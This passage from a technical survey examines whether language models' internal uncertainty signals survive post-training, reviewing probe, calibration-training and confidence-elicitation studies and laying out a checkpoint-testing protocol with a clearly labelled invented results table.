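An outside intervention can bring stated confidence closer to the internal signal. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe's prediction to set the steering strength for each question, so that the model would state the probe's estimate as its confidence. On the competition problems in MATH, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5 7B.

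A similar gap exists in forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that, in an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict future events, probes on the hidden states were substantially better calibrated than the model's forecasts. The result also held for two larger models. In these experiments, the forecast was largely fixed before the model began to reason in writing.

### Did post-training break the link?

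If preference training removed a link between internal uncertainty and stated confidence, base models should have that link. Miao and Ungar's results suggest it is weak there too, at least in Qwen2.5 7B.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, provide more evidence that next-word prediction alone doesn't create such a link. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on only classical Chinese. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text, on 92 descriptions each of real events, invented events, and real historical figures doing invented things. One description in the last group has the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events, and 133 for real figures doing invented things, so the model had learned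 something about which events belong in the historical record.

The model's wording didn't reflect this. Phrases like "I have not heard" appeared in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of questions, but in only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. The difference is only suggestive, because it comes from seven checkpoints of one training run. The model had apparently picked up a convention from classical texts, in which officials often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese base models. Counting their own, six of the eight models assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history, but none expressed uncertainty accordingly. They conclude that a model needs explicit training, such as RLHF, to say that it doesn't know.

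That conclusion goes further than the data support. The largest of these models has 1.56 billion parameters, and perplexity measures how improbable a given text is under the model, not how uncertain the model is about its own answer. Kadavath's team, by contrast, got reasonably calibrated P(True) scores from a 52B base model with 20 examples in the prompt. A large base model can therefore report its uncertainty when given examples, even if it wouldn't do so without them.

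The most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, they compared these ratings with the probability each model gave its chosen option.

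| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between average stated and token confidence | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Correlation across individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The first row is only limited evidence that instruction tuning broke a weak link between internal and stated confidence. Each data point in that correlation is an average over one combination of model, task and prompt. The correlation therefore shows whether average internal and stated confidence rise together across these combinations, not whether a given model's stated confidence falls when its internal confidence does. The averages for instruction-tuned models are also bunched near the top of both scales, which leaves little variation to correlate.

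The second row is more directly relevant to erasure. Across individual questions, the link was slightly stronger in the instruction-tuned models, though the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.054). On two tasks with free-form answers, stated confidence also usually followed semantic entropy more closely after instruction tuning. The link was weak in both groups, but these results don't suggest that post-training removed it.

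Post-training made the confidence ratings higher and less calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same result with three ways of asking for confidence. Instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with every chat template tested. This fits the finding that reward models often give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

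A difference in prompts weakens the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The prompts for the base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while those for the instruction-tuned models only described the format. This matters because adding criticism, praise or even irrelevant text at the start of the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token confidence.

### When stated confidence is the better signal

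Stated confidence can still be more useful than token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) compared the two in the RLHF models ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, the stated percentages were typically better calibrated than the models' probabilities for their answers, often with half the expected calibration error.

Stated confidence could still be the damaged signal, because the comparison was with token probabilities that RLHF had already pushed toward 0 and 1. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, gives every answer a token probability of 99%, and always states 80% confidence. Its ECE is 0.24 for token confidence and 0.05 for stated confidence, but neither signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The result shows that stated confidence was on a better scale, which is possible without a close link to the model's internal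 uncertainty.

Later studies reached different conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one in which token confidence was better for less common questions and another in which sample agreement was better than stated confidence. It also shows that which signal looks better can depend on the choice of measurement, even for the same answers.

### Training models to state their uncertainty

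If the information exists but doesn't reach the text, training might connect the two. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and then gives each possible rating i from 0 to 100 a probability q_i. The loss is

loss = Σ q_i (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability p, stating confidence c has an expected loss of

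p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c equals p. With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for stating 70% and about 0.27 for stating 95%. Unlike ordinary preference training, this loss penalizes a model for overstating its confidence.

The team trained three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four datasets that weren't part of the training:

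| Model | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The increase in AUROC matters more than the drop in ECE, because lowering all the ratings wouldn't raise AUROC. After training with percentages, the Llama model was also better at rating its confidence in words ("high", "medium" or "low").

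Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning instead. A right answer with stated confidence c earns 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest at c = p. That maximum is p², so the reward also favors answers that are more likely to be right. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The final Brier score was 0.166, compared with 0.23 at best for stating the same confidence every time at that accuracy, so the trained ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

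In a separate comparison, the trained model gave more than 50% confidence to only 3.2% of its wrong answers. Rescaling the original model's confidence with a single temperature left 69.4% of wrong answers above that level.

Models can also be trained to match their stated confidence to something other than correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for stating confidence that matches the agreement among its own samples. If 60% of its samples support a sentence, it should state about 60%, even if the sentence is false. Smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration discourage the model from getting worse at either.

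The metacognitive feedback is an extra step. After each response, the model predicts how well its stated confidence matches its sample agreement. The algorithm scores this prediction as

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

Training then gives responses with an above-average match up to twice their usual weight, depending on Z. The average match over ten datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 in Qwen3 8B. Without the extra step, reinforcement learning reached 0.77 in Llama but only 0.51 in Qwen.

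This target comes closer to testing the link between stated confidence and the internal signal, because it concerns the model's own behavior. But a model that faithfully reports how often it gives an answer will still state 100% confidence in a wrong answer that it gives every time.

### A preregistered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B that failed. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. After training, AUROC was 0.509, and accuracy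 had fallen by 7.6 percentage points.

The model got all ten samples right on 48% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36%, with few cases in between. The filter kept only the questions that the model mostly got right, so nearly all the remaining targets were near 95%. The model could therefore do well by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. It was 0.501 in a control run with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. However, the model almost always gave one of two ratings. It stated 95% confidence for about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for nearly all the rest, of which 22% were right. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The result comes from one model and one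 training run, and needs replication.

### Elicitation or new learning?

These methods could work by eliciting a signal the model already had or by teaching it a new way to predict its errors. Cacioli's probes provide the clearest support for elicitation. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on Gemma's middle layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 that the model's stated confidence reached after training. The hidden states therefore contained more than enough information to account for the improvement. However, the probe was trained on labeled answers and may have relied partly on question difficulty.

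Guo and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after their training, at the token where it states its confidence. They used centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry, and it stayed close to 1 in every layer. The model's output probabilities changed almost only at the confidence digit, and hardly at all during the reasoning. They conclude that training sharpened a structure that was already there. This is plausible, but a small change along one direction can alter the confidence rating without much affecting the overall geometry.

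Training the model instead to flag doubtful steps during its reasoning changed the late layers considerably. The model may therefore need only a better readout to state its confidence at the end, but it seems to need new internal computation to flag doubts as it reasons.

Training on only 2,000 examples also suggests elicitation, since that is few for learning to judge answers from scratch. But those examples included information about which answers were right, and a model that already distinguishes obscure topics from familiar ones could quickly learn to state less confidence on the obscure ones. Training on shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also removes any connection between the targets and difficulty.

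ConfTuner shows that a model can learn to estimate confidence without access to the answering model's internal states. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama must have based its ratings on the questions and answers themselves, and a model trained to rate its own answers could be doing much the same.

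ConfTuner, the metacognitive method and Cacioli's experiment all start from post-trained models, so if their training elicits an existing signal, that signal survived post-training. Their success wouldn't show whether preference training had weakened the link between the signal and stated confidence. To test that, researchers would have to give a base model and its post-trained version the same confidence training and check whether the post-trained version needs more examples to reach the same AUROC.

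## How to test whether uncertainty survived fine-tuning

One test measures how well each uncertainty signal separates right answers from wrong ones at each checkpoint of an open model family, without changing the weights. This is faster than giving a base model and its post-trained version the same confidence training, which changes both models. The measurements are simple, and most of the work is ruling out other reasons for a difference between checkpoints.

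### Checkpoints, questions and grading

Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B both come with base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. The first step is to check that the checkpoints differ enough for a test to be informative. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) studied whether probes for harmful requests keep working on models trained from the same base. In a preliminary run, the hidden states of models trained only with reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. Almost any probe would have kept working after such a small change, so Tsatsos left those models out.

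A good test uses several thousand short factual questions from at least two datasets, such as TriviaQA and PopQA, and prompts the model to give only the answer. The researcher divides the questions into training, validation and test sets before running any model, and keeps related questions in the same set. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) splits PopQA so that no entity or question template from the training set appears in the test set. Otherwise, a probe trained on several questions about an obscure film could do well on another question about it based on the title alone.

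Grading needs care because post-training changes how models phrase their answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared automatic graders with a human on 100 answers from each of three datasets. A language model judge agreed with the human on 94% to 98% of the answers. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, agreed on 95% for PopQA but only 55% for SciQ. A word-overlap grader might accept a base model's "Jefferson" but reject a full sentence from the post-trained model, and the probe would then learn to detect full sentences. It is safer to use one judge for all checkpoints and check a sample from each by hand.

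### Shared answers and own answers

The test uses two sets of answers for each checkpoint. The shared set combines answers from all four checkpoints, each graded once, and every checkpoint processes the same question-answer pairs. Because the labels are identical, any change in the result must come from the models. But this set can't settle the question alone, because a model's uncertainty about an answer it is given isn't the same as its uncertainty about an answer it generated.

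The other set contains each checkpoint's own answers and their labels. This set matters most, but it is harder to interpret because the labels change when the answers do. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons between two models aren't paired when the models' outputs differ, even if the questions are the same. It helps to report results both for all questions and for only those on which every checkpoint gives the same answer.

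### Two prompt formats and five signals

Run everything with and without the chat template, since the template accounted for much of the rise in confident errors in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Use the same instruction and the same worked examples for all checkpoints. For each question, record:

- token confidence, both for the whole answer and per token, along with the logits, so that you can try other temperatures later
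- sample agreement over about 20 answers, at a temperature of 1 and at a higher one
- P(True), with the same worked examples each time
- stated confidence, as a percentage
- the hidden state at the last token of the answer, at every layer, for the probes

Reading the state at the last answer token avoids favoring post-trained models, which may have learned to collect information at the template's own tokens.

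Fitting a probe to the output probabilities can also help check whether the hidden states contain information that the outputs lack. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested six models on following a variable through a Python program. When a model got the value wrong, a probe could often recover the right one, but it never did better than the model's own logits.

In Srey and colleagues' experiments, a probe on the final hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.753 for a probe on the ten highest token probabilities. Some of this gap may come from the hidden-state probe learning which topics are hard, rather than from hidden knowledge, because the hidden state also encodes the question's topic and the ten probabilities mostly don't.

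### Fitting the probes

The test is to fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness at every layer of every checkpoint, choose the layer and regularization strength on the validation set, and then use the test set once. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.018. If the layer were chosen on the test set, the best of 32 independent useless probes would score about 0.54 on average. Real layers are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but it is large enough that Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own earlier analyses because they had chosen the layer by test accuracy.

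The best layer can differ between checkpoints. Tsatsos found that it ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B depending on which groups of prompts were in the training data, so a shift of a few layers between checkpoints means little.

Linear probes are a good default. Srey and colleagues compared them with two types of small neural network. The networks added little when the input was the hidden state and generally did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar datasets. But if a linear probe fails after post-training, it is worth trying a small network before concluding that the signal is gone.

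Every probe also needs the same number of labels, with the same share of right answers. A formula from Wu and Wei shows how much this matters. They fitted probes that judge whether a statement is true, and described the probe error, 1 − AUROC, as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For Qwen2.5 base models and a probe that reads every layer, E(N) is 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400. A 7B model then reaches an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. Someone who used 10,000 labels for the base model and 1,000 for the post-trained one would measure a 0.18 drop in AUROC even if the two models were identical.

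Simpler probes on easier tasks need far fewer labels. Srey and colleagues got most of the benefit with 128 to 256 labels. The safest approach is to fit each probe with several label counts, such as 250, 1,000 and 4,000, and compare the curves.

### What the controls rule out

**Shuffled labels** test the procedure. This control shuffles the labels across questions before the data are divided, then reruns everything, including the choice of layer. The AUROC should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the test data have probably influenced the fitting or the choice of layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines this control with a split that keeps both versions of each question together. Both precautions are needed because shuffling gives near-duplicate questions unrelated labels, so it can't reveal a probe that relies on recognizing them. It also can't reveal a probe that relies on question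 difficulty, because shuffling breaks the link between difficulty and the labels.

**A classifier that sees only the question text** controls for question difficulty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several shortcuts that it can expose. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject alone can predict correctness. Yes/no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Answer keys may also be incomplete. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and a probe can learn which subjects have this problem.

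Seo and colleagues estimate self-knowledge by subtracting the AUROC of a question-only classifier from the AUROC of the probe. This is a reasonable first check, but AUROC values aren't additive, and if the text classifier is weak, the difference still partly reflects how difficult the questions are. A better test compares a classifier that uses text features with one that uses the same features plus the probe's output.

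Subhnil and colleagues made both comparisons on two Qwen3 reasoning models. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The team had decided in advance that a probe must beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using hidden information, and the probe fell short. Adding its output to the text features did improve the predictions, so the hidden states contributed some information that those features lacked. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the chosen text classifier, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe look better.

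**Entity popularity** is a shortcut that a simple text classifier may not fully capture, because it doesn't know which names are famous. PopQA includes a popularity figure for every entity, so you can sort the questions into ten popularity bands, calculate AUROC within each, and average the results. If the probe's advantage disappears, it was mostly detecting fame, which it could do equally well before and after post-training. However, popularity doesn't explain everything. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.41 when using popularity to predict which false answers on PopQA were hard to detect.

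**Held-out datasets** show whether a probe has learned something general or the habits of one benchmark. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets, which they grouped into short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Four of the inputs gave these AUROCs:

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same question type | New question type |
|---|---|---|---|
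| Last token's final hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The first column averages five models, while the other two come from Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences between columns aren't meaningful, but the contrast in the last column is large. Internal variance consists of two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, plus the average token entropy. With only these three numbers as input, a probe can't learn much about which topics are hard in a particular dataset. The full hidden state gives it thousands of numbers, which helps on familiar questions but hurts on new ones.

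The full hidden state is the better input for detecting whether uncertainty information is present, and internal variance is a useful second check. A probe fitted on trivia and tested on multiple-choice questions can score about 0.60 even on a model that has lost none of this information, so comparisons between checkpoints must use the same training and test datasets.

A probe's advantage over a classifier that uses the question text can also shrink on new data. The harmfulness probes that Tsatsos tested beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on one set of prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on another.

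### Has the signal moved?

After fitting a new probe to each checkpoint, researchers can apply the base model's probe unchanged to the later checkpoints and score it against each checkpoint's own labels. The probe keeps the same layer, the same weights, and the same means and standard deviations for standardizing the hidden states.

Suppose the base model's hidden state is (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones, and post-training changes these to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the base model uses only the first number, which is now always 0, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A new probe trained on the post-trained model uses the second number and classifies every answer correctly. Testing only the old probe would make the information look erased when it had moved to the second number.

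If the old and new probes both fail, the signal is undetectable with this kind of probe and this number of labels. If the old probe works but the new one doesn't, the problem is how the new probe was fitted. The old probe is also linear, so the best linear probe for the new checkpoint must do at least as well.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, shows how often fine-tuning moves the signals that probes detect. Duan fitted probes for properties such as harmful requests and personal data to two instruction-tuned models, then fine-tuned the models further. The frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. Duan fitted new probes in 42 cases, and these recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

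Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of states made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a correspondence between the two models' states. The same mismatched-pair control would be useful for BaseCal, which also maps post-trained states to base states.

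The angle between two probes is a poor substitute for this test. Tsatsos found that post-training rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, yet the frozen probe's AUROC never fell by more than 0.015 on either of two prompt sets. Even in a simple model where rotation does reduce class separation, a 30° rotation lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87.

### Does the model use the signal?

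A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from hidden states even at positions where steering and patching had no effect on the model's stated confidence. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features used by a truth probe also affect the answers of Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of simpler features, and removed some of those features while the model labeled statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped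 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips weren't a sign of a broken model.

Deleting the probe's direction from the hidden state doesn't remove the information, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. If a hidden state stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as counting open brackets, a new probe fitted after the deletion was as accurate as the original had been before it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) finds the same for information about a prompt's language. Removing a set of language-related directions could reduce the old probe's performance to the level obtained with shuffled labels, while a new probe still performed near its maximum.

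Jiang deletes one direction, fits a new probe, deletes that probe's direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting all these directions together reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

The same method would work for uncertainty. To test stated confidence, researchers can delete the directions that predict correctness at the line break after the answer, where Kumaran's team found a stored evaluation, and let the model continue. If the AUROC of its stated confidence falls toward 0.5, and deleting random directions has no such effect, the model was using that information. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may rely on a nonlinear version or a copy at another position. To test token confidence, researchers have to make the deletion at the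 end of the question, before the model writes its answer. Running both tests on the base and final checkpoints shows whether post-training weakened the link between this information and the model's confidence.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each checkpoint answers 1,000 test questions and gets 500 right. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Signal | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
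|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.75 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Token confidence, best temperature | 0.75 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.03 | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Sample agreement | 0.76 / 0.05 | 0.74 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.31 |
| P(True) | 0.68 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.41 |
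| New probe for each checkpoint | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.05 |
| Base model's probe, unchanged | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.17 |
| Question text only | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.67 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.05 |

Which differences are large enough to count? A standard formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of A with n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers:

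SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.75 with 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.015. The difference between two independent AUROCs of this size has a standard error of 0.022, so anything smaller than about 0.04 could easily be chance.

The checkpoints' scores on the shared answers are correlated, which makes the comparison more precise. With a correlation of 0.8, differences of 0.02 start to be detectable. In practice, bootstrapping gives better intervals, which involves resampling the questions with replacement and recomputing the difference a thousand times.

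Testing five signals at three later checkpoints adds 15 comparisons to the table. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 54%. One remedy is to choose the main comparison in advance, and another is to require a difference of about 0.06.

By these standards, the fall in token confidence's score from 0.75 to 0.73 doesn't count as a loss of signal. Its ECE rises sharply, but fitting a single temperature removes most of the error, so post-training rescaled this signal. Sample agreement's score falls by 0.13, which does count as a loss. The samples have probably become too uniform, since the probabilities behind them still rank the answers well. Stated confidence is nearly uninformative at every checkpoint, including the base model, so post-training raised the stated percentages but didn't create the gap between their score and the probe's.

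The new probes do equally well before and after post-training. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.04, which rules out a loss of 0.05 but not one of 0.03. Four times as many questions would halve the interval. The probe trained on the base model falls to 0.67 on the final checkpoint, so the model now encodes the signal differently.

The new probes beat the question-text classifier by 0.13 in both the base and final models, which suggests that the part of the signal beyond question difficulty survived. If the new probe for the final checkpoint had scored 0.67, nearly all of the signal specific to the model would have been lost, even though 0.67 is well above chance. Someone without the text classifier might have reported that the signal had weakened but survived.

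AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers, but ECE does. If accuracy differs between checkpoints, you can balance right and wrong answers when you fit the probes, but you should calculate ECE on all the questions.

### Testing a model without its weights

If you can see only a model's text, you can measure its stated confidence and how often its sampled answers agree. The output comes from the hidden states, so if sample agreement ranks the model's answers by likely correctness clearly better than the question text does, post-training hasn't erased the signal. A poor result could come from any of the four changes. If the developer hasn't released the base model, nobody outside the developer can tell whether post-training caused the poor result.

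With access to token probabilities, you can also measure token confidence and P(True). If the probabilities include the main alternatives to each token, you can test whether fine-tuning rescaled them by fitting a temperature on some questions and measuring ECE and AUROC on others. An AUROC near 0.5 at every temperature would show that token confidence no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, though the hidden states might still distinguish them.

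Another option is to run the model's answers through a different, open model and probe that one. Srey and colleagues found that this sometimes worked at least as well as probing the original model. It is a practical way to catch a closed model's errors, but it can't show what that model's hidden states contain. Its success is also one more reason to suspect that ordinary probes partly measure difficulty.

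### From results to verdicts

It is best to set the thresholds before looking at the results. Duan and Subhnil et al. both fixed a difference of 0.05 in advance, and the table below uses the same threshold. "Holds" means that the 95% interval rules out an AUROC loss of 0.05 or more from the base model. "Falls" means a loss of at least 0.05 with an interval that excludes zero. If a new probe falls but still clearly beats the question-text classifier, the loss is partial. Disconnection can occur with either "holds" or "falls", and post-training caused it only if stated confidence worked better in the base model.

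| Token confidence at its best temperature | Stated confidence | New probe for the later checkpoint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds, and ECE drops to near the base model's | Any result | Holds and beats question text | Rescaling |
| Falls | Any result | Holds and beats question text | Output-only loss of ranking |
| Any result | Ranks answers far worse than the probe, and deleting the probe's directions doesn't affect it | Holds and beats question text | Disconnection |
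| Falls to the level of question text or below | No better than question text | Falls to the level of question text at every layer, even with a small network and more labels | Erasure |
| Any result | Any result | Intervals are too wide, the two prompt formats disagree, or the base model's probe never beat question text | Undecided |
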